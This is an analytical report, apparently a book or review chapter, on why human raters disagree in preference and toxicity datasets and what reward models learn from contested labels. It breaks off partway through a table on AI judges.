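Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes for the disagreement. Many pairs had more than one cause, so the category percentages add up to about 160% for each dataset.

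| What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| What the prompt was asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
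| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the model was capable of the task | 4% | 4% |

Raters disagreed about format when they compared two answers about the hot pots of Chongqing and Chengdu, one with a numbered list and the other with headings. Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat differed in difficulty because only one included the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics. Raters also had to choose between two nonsense poems written for a user who had asked for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky".

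Three of the researchers then coded the same 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they would find the same causes. Their agreement was moderate. Cohen's kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as a match, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. With so few pairs, the larger percentages in the table could be off by about ten points.

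### Mistakes in answers and mistakes by raters

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement in these datasets comes from raters' individual preferences rather than error. The coders found no mistake in the answers in 86% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 76% of the diverging HelpSteer2 pairs.

But this category covers mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts, and raters can make mistakes of their own on any pair. If a rater had clicked the wrong button on the necklace pair, the coders would still have seen a long answer and a short one, and would reasonably have attributed the disagreement to length. The category can also overstate rater error, because two raters may notice the same mistake in an answer and disagree about how much it matters.

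The coding therefore shows that raters usually had a sensible reason to disagree, but not that they disagreed for that reason. It would help to know how often raters agreed on pairs that differed just as much in length. If they agreed on most of them, length alone would be a weaker explanation for the splits.

### Why politics has a small part in these data

Most of the disagreement in the table is about style or what the user wanted. Disagreement over moral and political values arises mainly through refusals, which are common only in MultiPref. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data, including one that asks why Latinos are privileged. Both answers to that prompt rejected its premise, and raters disagreed over which did so better.

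Raters may still differ in their values more often than these results suggest. Both datasets consist mostly of everyday requests, and their raters came from limited pools. MultiPref used 189 people fluent in English, and HelpSteer2's raters were all based in the United States. The answers they compared may also have been too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested four training methods on PRISM, a dataset designed to bring out differences in values. It found that the methods struggled to learn some preferences, such as those for traditional or secular values, and attributed this to the similarity of the answers. If both answers take the same moral position, raters who disagree about that position can't show it by choosing between them.

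### Who finds a post racist

Research on toxic language shows disagreements about values more clearly, because the material is contentious and researchers often ask raters about themselves. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate the same 15 social media posts and fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. Five of the posts were anti-Black, such as one with the question "Where is white history month?"

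The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with rating the anti-Black posts as racist. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, and the figures for gender are converted from the difference between women's and men's averages.

| Rater's trait | Correlation with racism ratings | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 33% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | 28% |
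| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | 22% |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 19% |
| Being a woman | 0.17 | 3% |
| Being Black | not significant | – |

Beliefs predict who will dissent far better than gender or race does. Even so, about four-fifths of the variation was between people with similar politics, and 97% was between people of the same gender. Black participants rated the posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but race accounted for only about 1% of the variance. People who hold one of these beliefs often hold another, so adding up their shares of the variance would be misleading.

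The correlations are good evidence that much of the dissent was not careless. The racist beliefs scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, which overlaps with the subject of the posts, and people who answered at random would not have expressed matching opinions on the scale and in their ratings. However, the correlations use each person's average over five posts, which evens out slips, so a belief would explain less of the variation in single ratings.

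Whether dissenters were stricter or more lenient than other raters depended on the kind of post. Conservative participants were less likely than others to find anti-Black posts offensive, but more likely to object to harmless posts in African American English. An audit that compares raters with the majority could therefore grade the same person differently depending on which posts are in the batch.

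Sap and colleagues also ran a study closer to ordinary data collection, with 173 raters, 571 posts and six ratings per post. The links between raters' beliefs or identities and their ratings were weaker. Racist beliefs and views on hate speech still correlated with ratings of anti-Black posts, but politics, race and gender had no clear effect. One reason may be that this study measured each belief with a single question.

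### Group differences and individual habits

A difference between groups can appear by chance when each rater labels many items. POPQUORN, a dataset of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, has about 13,000 usable ratings from 262 people, or about 50 each. If one woman in the sample is unusually strict, treating her 50 ratings as independent can make her strictness look like a difference between women and men.

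In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analyzed four datasets of harmful language, giving each rater and each comment an individual baseline. In POPQUORN and a hate speech dataset with 1,385 raters, no personal characteristic had a clear effect of its own. POPQUORN's creators had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues think the individual baselines may explain the difference.

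Their method deliberately shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so finding no effect doesn't prove that groups have the same opinions. Some traits mattered only in combination. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. An analysis of age alone would average these opposite effects and might find nothing. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores.

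The researchers also tested whether such findings would hold for new raters. They randomly split the 4,309 raters in D3CODE, a dataset covering several countries, into two halves with similar backgrounds. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. The only trait that mattered by itself each time was how much a person valued protecting others from harm, which is a moral belief rather than a demographic category.

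Raters' demographics can explain little of the variance in labels even when a small group of raters labels very differently. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in sexism labels, leaving 8% for raters' demographics and everything else. But the odds that a rater from Africa would call a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group.

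Group membership can explain little of the variance in ratings even when a group's usual opinion is the opposite of the majority's. Suppose 5% of raters belong to a group in which 20% find a post offensive, while 80% of the other raters do. Membership then explains only about 10% of the variance. A developer who dropped demographic information for that reason would miss this group's disagreement. But assuming that every member shares the group's usual opinion would be wrong for one in five of them.

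### Value-laden conversations in DICES and PRISM

Two datasets extended this kind of research to chatbots. DICES, released in 2023, contains the safety ratings Kohli used to test the Dawid–Skene procedure. It records raters' demographics and uses a graded safety scale (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*). Many people rated each conversation, so researchers can compare how different groups rated the same conversations, which most preference datasets do not allow.

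*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of people and topics. For this dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked them to discuss their values in some conversations and something controversial in others. At the start of each conversation, participants rated up to four answers from different models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines about what made an answer good.

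In a survey beforehand, participants broadly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values. The average importance rating for that was 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

The ratings also varied by region. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. But rankings also changed a good deal between random samples of 100 people, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

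Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which left much less room for the most common disagreement in MultiPref. Length, formatting, refusals and phrases such as "As an AI" together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The other 94% includes differences between models, between topics and in how participants used the slider, so not all of it is due to values.

No single model was most people's top choice. In the US sample, when the most popular model appeared alongside three others picked at random, participants preferred it to the other three 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance. If a developer gave everyone this model, more than half would still get an answer they liked less than one of the alternatives.

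PRISM is a poor source for measuring how often raters disagree, because participants wrote their own prompts and so seldom rated the same answers. Some prompts did overlap, such as when seven religious and seven nonreligious people asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed among people who had asked the same thing.

### When raters accept more than one answer

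A rater who has to pick a winner can't report that both answers are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot answers to 107 prompts about subjects such as language, religion and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason.

For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each approved by two or more of the three participants. Keeping only the most popular answer would discard the others. For one prompt, about the use of Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted practical advice about corporate life, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between the national language and office habits.

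The 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared standards than it appears. Participants accepted answers 65% of the time. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted a given answer 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two such answers. The result therefore mainly reflects how readily participants accepted answers. On a stricter test, 21.5% of prompts had at least two answers that all three participants accepted, only slightly more than the 18% expected by chance.

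Chua and colleagues also report that choosing a single winner for each prompt made one set of answers look dominant. Set A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although B had the most approvals overall. But answers tied for first on 44 prompts, so the tie-breaking rule could account for A's whole lead over B.

The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had thought about what they accepted. Those reasons can't show how common these opinions are in Malaysia, and Chua and colleagues don't claim that they do. The sample included 15 women and five men, and most participants had a university degree. With three people per prompt, a single careless judgment could decide whether an answer had majority support.

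The study still helps interpret preference data. If three raters split 2–1 between two answers, all three may have found both acceptable. In that case, a developer who trains a model to avoid the less popular answer would be greatly overestimating the raters' objection to it.

### The line between offensive and hateful

Hate speech datasets often ask raters to place posts in categories whose boundaries are unclear. In HateXplain, three crowd workers labeled each of about 20,000 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza and colleagues found that the workers disagreed on almost half of the posts. In the test set, 950 posts had split labels, and for 405 of these (42.6%) the workers disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

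Muhumuza and colleagues argue that disagreement is concentrated at the boundary between offensive and hateful posts. It is common there, but raters could also have split between offensive and normal, between hateful and normal, or three ways. The statistical test they cite compares disagreement rates by majority label, which were 68% for offensive posts, 51% for hateful ones and 36% for normal ones. These rates fit an unclear boundary between offensive and hateful, but the rate for offensive posts could also be highest because offensive is the middle category, with a boundary on either side.

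Their best evidence that misreading didn't cause the disagreement comes from the words raters highlighted to justify their labels. They measured overlap as the number of words both raters highlighted divided by the number that either highlighted. The average overlap was 0.59 when one rater chose "hateful" and the other "offensive", about the same as when both chose the same label (0.57). Some raters who disagreed had highlighted exactly the same words.

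These raters had probably read the post and noticed the same things in it. But they could still have misunderstood the guidelines or clicked the wrong label, and in a short post they may have highlighted the same words because there were few to choose from. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three labels per post aren't enough to tell whether a rater made a mistake or had a different threshold for calling a post hateful. The same raters' labels on other posts could help, since 106 people had each labeled at least 50 posts in the training portion. If some of them consistently called borderline posts hateful, that would suggest a personal threshold.

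### Three raters for each Arabic dialect

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) covers 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, the same three speakers labeled every comment as sexist or not. The raters disagreed on 34.1% of the comments.

The raters differed in how readily they labeled comments sexist. In the Moroccan group, one rater applied the label to 33% of comments and another to 55%. The Egyptian raters were much closer, at 32% to 36%. Random slips could not easily produce the Moroccan gap over more than 2,000 comments, so those raters probably had different thresholds.

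Two checks suggest that the raters were careful. On average, they gave the expected label to 98.3% of 450 clear-cut comments hidden among the others, and when they saw a comment again in a later batch, they repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time. None of the nine stood out as unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also reports that inconsistency varied gradually from rater to rater, with no separate group of bad raters.

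The repeated labels also give a rough estimate of how much disagreement slips could cause. Suppose three raters have the same opinion of every comment and disagree only because each sometimes slips, independently and at the same rate. If the chance of a slip on a comment is e, a rater will give two different labels on two occasions with probability 2e(1 − e), and three raters will split with probability 3e(1 − e). Splits should then be one and a half times as common as changed labels, even if some comments cause more slips than others. Raters changed their labels 6.6% of the time, so slips should have split them on about 10% of comments, but they split on more than three times as many.

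Majority labels can hide these differences when developers evaluate a model. Bazaid and Zubiaga read 245 comments that at least some of their models had misclassified. Nineteen made derogatory generalizations about women but had a majority label of "not sexist". For 14 of these, one of the three raters had chosen "sexist", so a model that agreed with that rater would be marked wrong. The stronger models disagreed with the majority on 30–45% of the comments that split the raters, while a rater chosen at random from the three would disagree with it on a third of them.

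Three people can't represent the range of opinion in a country, and these raters were all aged 20 to 31. The selection process may also have reduced disagreement. In a first pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga accepted anyone who lived in the country, but some participants' labels differed sharply from the rest. They then also required raters to be citizens who were born there. This was a reasonable way to find people who knew the dialect and culture, but it may have excluded some people who rated carefully but disagreed with the others. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately included many comments that were likely to be sexist, and raters might have split less often on an ordinary sample.

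The estimate from repeated labels may count mistakes as settled opinions, because a rater can remember and repeat a slip or misunderstand the guidelines both times. The consistency check also covered only 96 comments. If a third of those were contested, only about 30 could be used to check whether a dissenting rater would dissent again.

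## Repeat tests: whether a dissenting rating reflects a stable opinion

Zhang and colleagues could usually find a sensible reason why raters had split over a pair of answers, but they could not tell whether the same raters would split the same way again. A rater who preferred the short necklace answer on Monday might prefer the long one on Thursday. A dissenting rating that changes like this need not be a mistake, but it doesn't reflect a stable opinion.

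In the latest version of their paper, now titled *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues mainly object that the labels in preference data may not record preferences at all. They argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine the labels. The objection applies to majority voting and also to methods that preserve dissent, which could preserve an opinion that nobody holds.

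### Answers from people with no opinion

Evidence for non-attitudes goes back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. This suggested that many had no opinion and had answered anyway. According to later work summarized by Ghafouri and colleagues, people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and results change sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an answer.

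People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever stands out at the time, as the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995. For example, they react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. Some choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B the higher score when they rate each one. MultiPref's raters made choices and HelpSteer2's gave scores, so the same person could in principle have favored one response in MultiPref and the other in HelpSteer2.

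A constructed preference can still be useful for training because, unlike a non-attitude, it contains a tendency toward one option. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can reasonably train on it.

Repeat tests can't detect raters who understand the question differently. Someone with an unusual idea of what "helpful" means will probably give the same label next week. Survey researchers check for this problem by comparing groups who answer most items alike and looking for items where they still differ, a method called differential item functioning. A developer could also interview raters, or ask them separately whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written. If two raters agree on all the separate questions but not on helpfulness, they probably define helpfulness differently or weigh those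 qualities differently.

| What produced the rating | Same item again | Same item reworded | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Often changes | Often changes | No real reason |
| Preference constructed on the spot | May change | Changes with the wording | Reason depends on what stood out |
| Unusual reading of "helpful" | Stays the same | Stays the same | Different meaning of the word |
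| Settled taste | Stays the same | Stays the same | Same meaning, different taste |

### Identical answers, different scores

Some PRISM participants happened to score an identical exchange with the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale, with an average gap of 35 points.

They classified 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes. For example, one participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 (32%) were constructed preferences. In one, a participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. Four were measurement failures, including one in which a participant gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the prompt.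 The last case looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are in preference data. The researchers selected the 44 cases because their scores were inconsistent, and they don't report how many identical exchanges received similar scores. The paper's closest figure to an overall rate is 20% (136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs). But the two answers differed in more than half of those 136 pairs, so the participant may have liked one better.

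The paper also states that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56% of similar pairs. An appendix reports a comparable rate, 55%, for about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. PRISM's 8,011 conversations, with up to four different answers to each opening prompt, would produce about 48,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt. If most of the 44,000 are such pairs, the 55% mainly reflects people giving different scores to different answers, as they were supposed to.

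Another weakness of the classification is that the researchers reserved "non-attitude" mainly for content about which they could not imagine a stable preference. All 25 cases with that label were therefore either social formulas, such as greetings and thanks, or factual exchanges. None of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative and other tasks received it. Raters in MultiPref mostly disagreed about length, format and refusals, so inconsistent scores for "Hello" are weak evidence about their disagreements.

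Carelessness could also explain many of the 25 cases. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear items consistently. But someone can pass those checks and still move a slider without much thought when rating a greeting.

### How often people change their choice

A repeat test can measure how often people repeat their judgments overall only if it includes judgments they might well repeat. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind on real preference pairs. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, with one answer in each pair written with access to personal details and the other without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden.

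On the repeat test, the raters preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a dissenting rating as a sign of a different viewpoint. Suppose every rater has a usual choice on each pair but makes the other choice a fifth of the time. A rater will then repeat a choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and two raters with identical tastes will also agree 68% of the time. The two groups of raters hired for InstructGPT had higher agreement rates, 73% and 77%. If their choices were as unstable as those in the repeat test, instability alone could account for all their disagreement.

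There are good reasons to doubt that they were. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the range would be wider after accounting for there being only ten participants. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes were to a tie rather than to the other answer. In the main study, 18% of judgments were ties. Someone who called ties that often and otherwise chose at random would have picked the same side again only 41% of the time.

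Labels are much more stable on other tasks. When the Arabic speakers in Bazaid and Zubiaga's study labeled the same items for sexism again, they gave the same label 93% of the time, yet they disagreed with each other more than three times as often as random slips would predict. The share of disagreement that comes from instability probably depends on the task, so a developer can't safely rely on a figure from someone else's data.

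Because of the low repeat rate, the ChatGPT study trained and tested its reward model only on "much better" pairs. Inconsistency on a repeat test is a more relevant reason for dropping a label than disagreement with other people. But the difference between 74% and 59% could be due to chance in such a small sample, and 59% is still well above 41%. Slight preferences seem to contain some information, as OpenAI's researchers found with low-confidence labels for summaries.

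Some researchers still exclude raters who disagree with the others. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one whose agreement with the other five was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among those five. A repeat test could have shown whether this person judged inconsistently or had stable but unusual preferences. Among the remaining five, 63% of disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a winner, rather than between people with opposite preferences.

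A rater can be confident in a label and still choose a different one later. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people judged how one sentence related to another and could choose several labels if they were unsure. They chose a single label in 83% of responses, and the researchers concluded that much of the variation came from differences between people. This is evidence that uncertainty wasn't widespread when people made their judgments, but they might have been equally sure of a different label a week later.

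### The same request in different words

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The study deliberately included many borderline requests. Nobody rated the same request twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered to differ only in wording.

| Subject of the pair | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
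|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% |
| All three | 16.7% |

One participant gave 100 to one reactor request and 0 to the other. It is hard to see what stable opinion could produce that.

The average ratings of the two reactor requests also differed (80 and 65), which means many participants reacted to the wording in the same direction. They may have done so because one request mentions "ignoring alarms", while the other asks for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" and could sound more like engineering. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a participant who saw a real difference within a pair would count as inconsistent.

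The 16.7% also includes ordinary fluctuation. If some raters would have changed their ratings by 30 points on an exact repeat, the new wording didn't cause their change. A proper test would give some raters the same wording twice and others two versions, then compare how much each group's ratings changed.

Four other pairs differed in substance, and the researchers decided which request in each was worse. In 7.9% of cases, participants rated the milder request at least 15 points higher. One participant gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such reversals as non-attitudes but acknowledge that they could reflect unusual values. Some participants may also have been confused about the scale.

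### When a consistency filter removes lenient raters

Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms participants into two halves by consistency and found that the less consistent half rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the less consistent raters would therefore raise the average harm rating. If their inconsistency were only noise, removing them would make the average more precise without moving it in a particular direction. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all raters equally gives too much weight to unstable, lenient judgments.

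That conclusion depends on how the researchers measured inconsistency. They grouped requests by theme, such as child harm or privacy, calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by the variance expected if they had grouped the same person's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means that the theme makes little difference to the person's ratings, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The measure did not involve repeated or reworded requests.

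But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose two people each rate five requests about child safety and five about finance, and both would give exactly the same ratings next week:

| | Child safety | Finance | Average | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by topic | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 65 | 0 |
| Judges by detail | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 1.1 |

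The second person looks inconsistent because they distinguish a parent's question from a predator's. They also have the lower average, since they don't treat every mention of child safety as dangerous. A filter based on this ratio would keep the first person and remove the second. The example doesn't show that this happened in PluriHarms, but the published results don't rule it out. The paper's finding that inconsistency varies gradually between people is uncertain for the same reason, because it uses the same ratio.

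The effect on majority verdicts is also smaller than the paper's headline figure. According to the abstract, removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. Groups of consistent raters reversed the verdict of groups drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and groups of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11 requests. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts.

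Even the 11% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. Many PluriHarms requests are borderline by design, so a random half of the participants might also reverse some verdicts, but the researchers don't report how many.

Leniency at least partly reflects a rater's viewpoint. Li and colleagues found that participants who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower harm ratings, while those with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found almost no link between such traits and their inconsistency ratio. This is evidence against the idea that the filter mainly removes a lenient social group, but it is weak because the traits explained only 2% of the variance in harm ratings, or 7% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits.

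The existing ratings could partly answer the question. Suppose careful raters give a dangerous request 90 and a harmless one 10. Someone who agrees with them but answers at random a third of the time will average about 77 and 23, because random answers pull both ratings towards the middle. A lenient rater might give 70 and 5. Noise would be the more likely explanation if the less consistent half of raters rated dangerous requests lower but harmless requests higher, while leniency would be more likely if they rated both lower.

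Exact repeats would be more conclusive. If the people the filter removes give nearly the same low ratings two weeks later, the filter is removing a viewpoint. It is removing noise if their ratings scatter widely around the strict raters' average. If their ratings scatter around a lower average, they are both erratic and lenient, and a developer could average several ratings from each of them to reduce the noise without discarding their opinion.

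### Asking raters to review their own labels

A repeat test shows whether a label changes, but not which of the two labels the rater would defend. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had annotators explain their labels and then judge, in a second round, whether each explanation supported its label. A label counts as an error if its annotators reject their own earlier reasoning, and as legitimate variation if they stand by it, even when others disagree.

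This method comes close to measuring error directly. It can also catch a slip that an ordinary repeat test would miss because the rater remembers the first answer and copies it. But people may defend a label to avoid admitting a mistake, and writing an explanation may give them an opinion they didn't have before. The study concerns whether one sentence follows from another, where people can argue about what the words imply. A rater who likes short answers has less to argue about, so the method might work less well for matters of taste.

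### Tired and distressed raters

A rater's opinion may stay the same while they are tired or upset, then change once they recover. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain, such as from reading about violence or self-harm, could shift what raters prefer. They suspect that strained raters favor answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

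Their model of the effect is simple:

observed preference = p₀ + f × δ

p₀ is the share of raters who would choose an answer under normal conditions, f is the share of labels that come from strained raters, and δ is how much strain changes their probability of choosing it. If 20% of labels come from strained raters and strain raises that probability by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53/47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift. With the weak training penalty of β = 0.1, optimization would turn 53/47 into odds of 3.3 to 1.

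The numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any raters. The evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. They propose a pilot study of emotional patterns in the answers of three versions of one language model. This could test their measuring tools, but testing whether strain affects raters would require records of individual raters over time or a controlled experiment.

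If the effect exists, it would be hard to detect with the usual checks. The ratings of people who work under the same conditions may all move in the same direction, so an audit based on consensus could flag the one rater who is well rested. A repeat test within the same shift could find perfectly consistent labels. To detect the effect, a developer would have to repeat some items after a break and record how long each rater had been working.

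Fatigue is a less speculative concern. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise developers to keep tasks short because long or complex ones raise the risk of mistakes. They don't measure how quickly preference labels get worse.

### What a routine check would cost

Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 budget. A more thorough version would add reworded items, and a research version would repeat 20–30% of items after one or two weeks and include interviews.

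The developer should also swap the order of the two answers, or a rater who always picks the one on the left will look perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high stability in a test that swapped the order, although its raters judged how similar two answers were, not which was better.

A small repeat test can identify people who answer at random, but it can't rank raters precisely. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15–20 repeated items per person. If a developer uses 20 and requires at least 14 matching choices, someone who flips a coin will pass about 6% of the time, and someone who normally repeats 80% of their choices will fail about 9% of the time. A careful rater may also choose differently the second time when two answers are almost equally good. Including some pairs in which one answer has a demonstrable mistake would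 help distinguish this from carelessness.

Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether giving less weight to inconsistent raters improves a reward model, and they describe this as an open question.

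## Training experiments: what standard reward models learn from contested labels

To find out what reward models learn when raters disagree, Zhang and colleagues trained several on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. For each dataset, they trained two main versions, one on majority labels and one on all the individual labels. They then tested both on about 500 held-out pairs from the same dataset.

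### Score gaps on agreed and contested pairs

A reward model that had learned which pairs people disagree on would give the two answers in each of those pairs similar scores. The table shows the Bradley–Terry models' confidence, measured as the average probability they assigned to the answer they scored higher.

| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
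|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed (no rater rejected the majority's choice) | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Tied (most raters called a tie) | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Contested | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Strongly contested (each answer had a rater who significantly preferred it) | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

On MultiPref, the models' confidence in their choices was about the same on contested pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it was slightly lower on contested pairs. But when Zhang and colleagues trained another type of model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores directly, the gap between its scores for the two responses was as large on strongly contested pairs as on agreed ones (with majority labels, 0.83 points against 0.81).

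They also tested whether a developer could find contested pairs by looking for small gaps. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their own models scored 0.44 to 0.49. On MultiPref, two much larger public reward models scored 0.49 (Skywork's, with 27 billion parameters) and 0.40 (NVIDIA's Nemotron, with 70 billion). Each test set had only about 70 strongly contested pairs, so these scores have a margin of error of roughly 0.08. Most are indistinguishable from chance, but Nemotron's is below 0.5 by more than that margin, which suggests that its gaps tended to be larger on contested pairs.

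The models did have smaller gaps on tied pairs, so the gap seems to reflect how different two answers are rather than how much people agree about them. Raters might be evenly divided between a long answer and a short one, or between a refusal and full compliance, even though those answers differ a great deal.

### Why keeping every label did not help

Training on all the labels made the models less confident, reflecting how often raters disagree. But confidence fell by similar amounts on agreed and contested pairs, so it did not show which pairs raters disagreed on. On MultiPref, it fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.80 to 0.66 on contested ones.

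The Bradley–Terry model can express an even split by giving two answers the same score, but each answer has only one score, which the model uses in every comparison. Suppose the necklace prompt has three answers: a plain short one, a better-written short one and a long one. Raters prefer the better short answer to the plain one 95% of the time. They split evenly between the long answer and either short one, because half want detail and half want brevity.

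An exact fit is impossible. The long answer would need the same score as both short answers, whose own scores have to be far apart. If the three comparisons are equally common, the best compromise puts the long answer halfway between the other two, 0.66 points from each:

| Comparison | Raters' split | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Better short answer against plain short answer | 95/5 | 79/21 |
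| Better short answer against long answer | 50/50 | 66/34 |
| Long answer against plain short answer | 50/50 | 66/34 |

The model underestimates the agreement on the first pair and predicts a preference on the other two where there is none. More labels would not change this. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the model's assumption that opinions vary by the same amount for every answer. The model can therefore represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores.

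A reward model also has to predict from the text alone whether people will disagree about answers outside its training data. This is at least partly possible, because distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores, did better than chance in the same tests.

A classifier is less constrained because it can give each item its own probabilities. When Muhumuza and colleagues trained hate speech classifiers on labels that preserved disagreement, the classifiers' confidence became more realistic on contested posts, but their accuracy did not improve. This result fits the explanation above. However, they used an older type of language model on a different task, and they only hypothesize that the result extends to reward models.

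Keeping all the labels didn't make the reward models better at predicting individual raters' choices either. On MultiPref, accuracy was 64.8% with all labels and 66.3% with majority labels. On HelpSteer2, it was 67.8% with all labels and 68.3% with majority labels. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment gives a developer little reason to prefer either kind of label for a standard reward model.

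### AI judges on contested pairs

Developers often use a language model as a judge to compare two answers instead of paying a person. Zhang and colleagues tested such a judge with the instructions from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. The judge could pick a winner or call a tie.

| Type of pair | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 73.1% | 64.6% |
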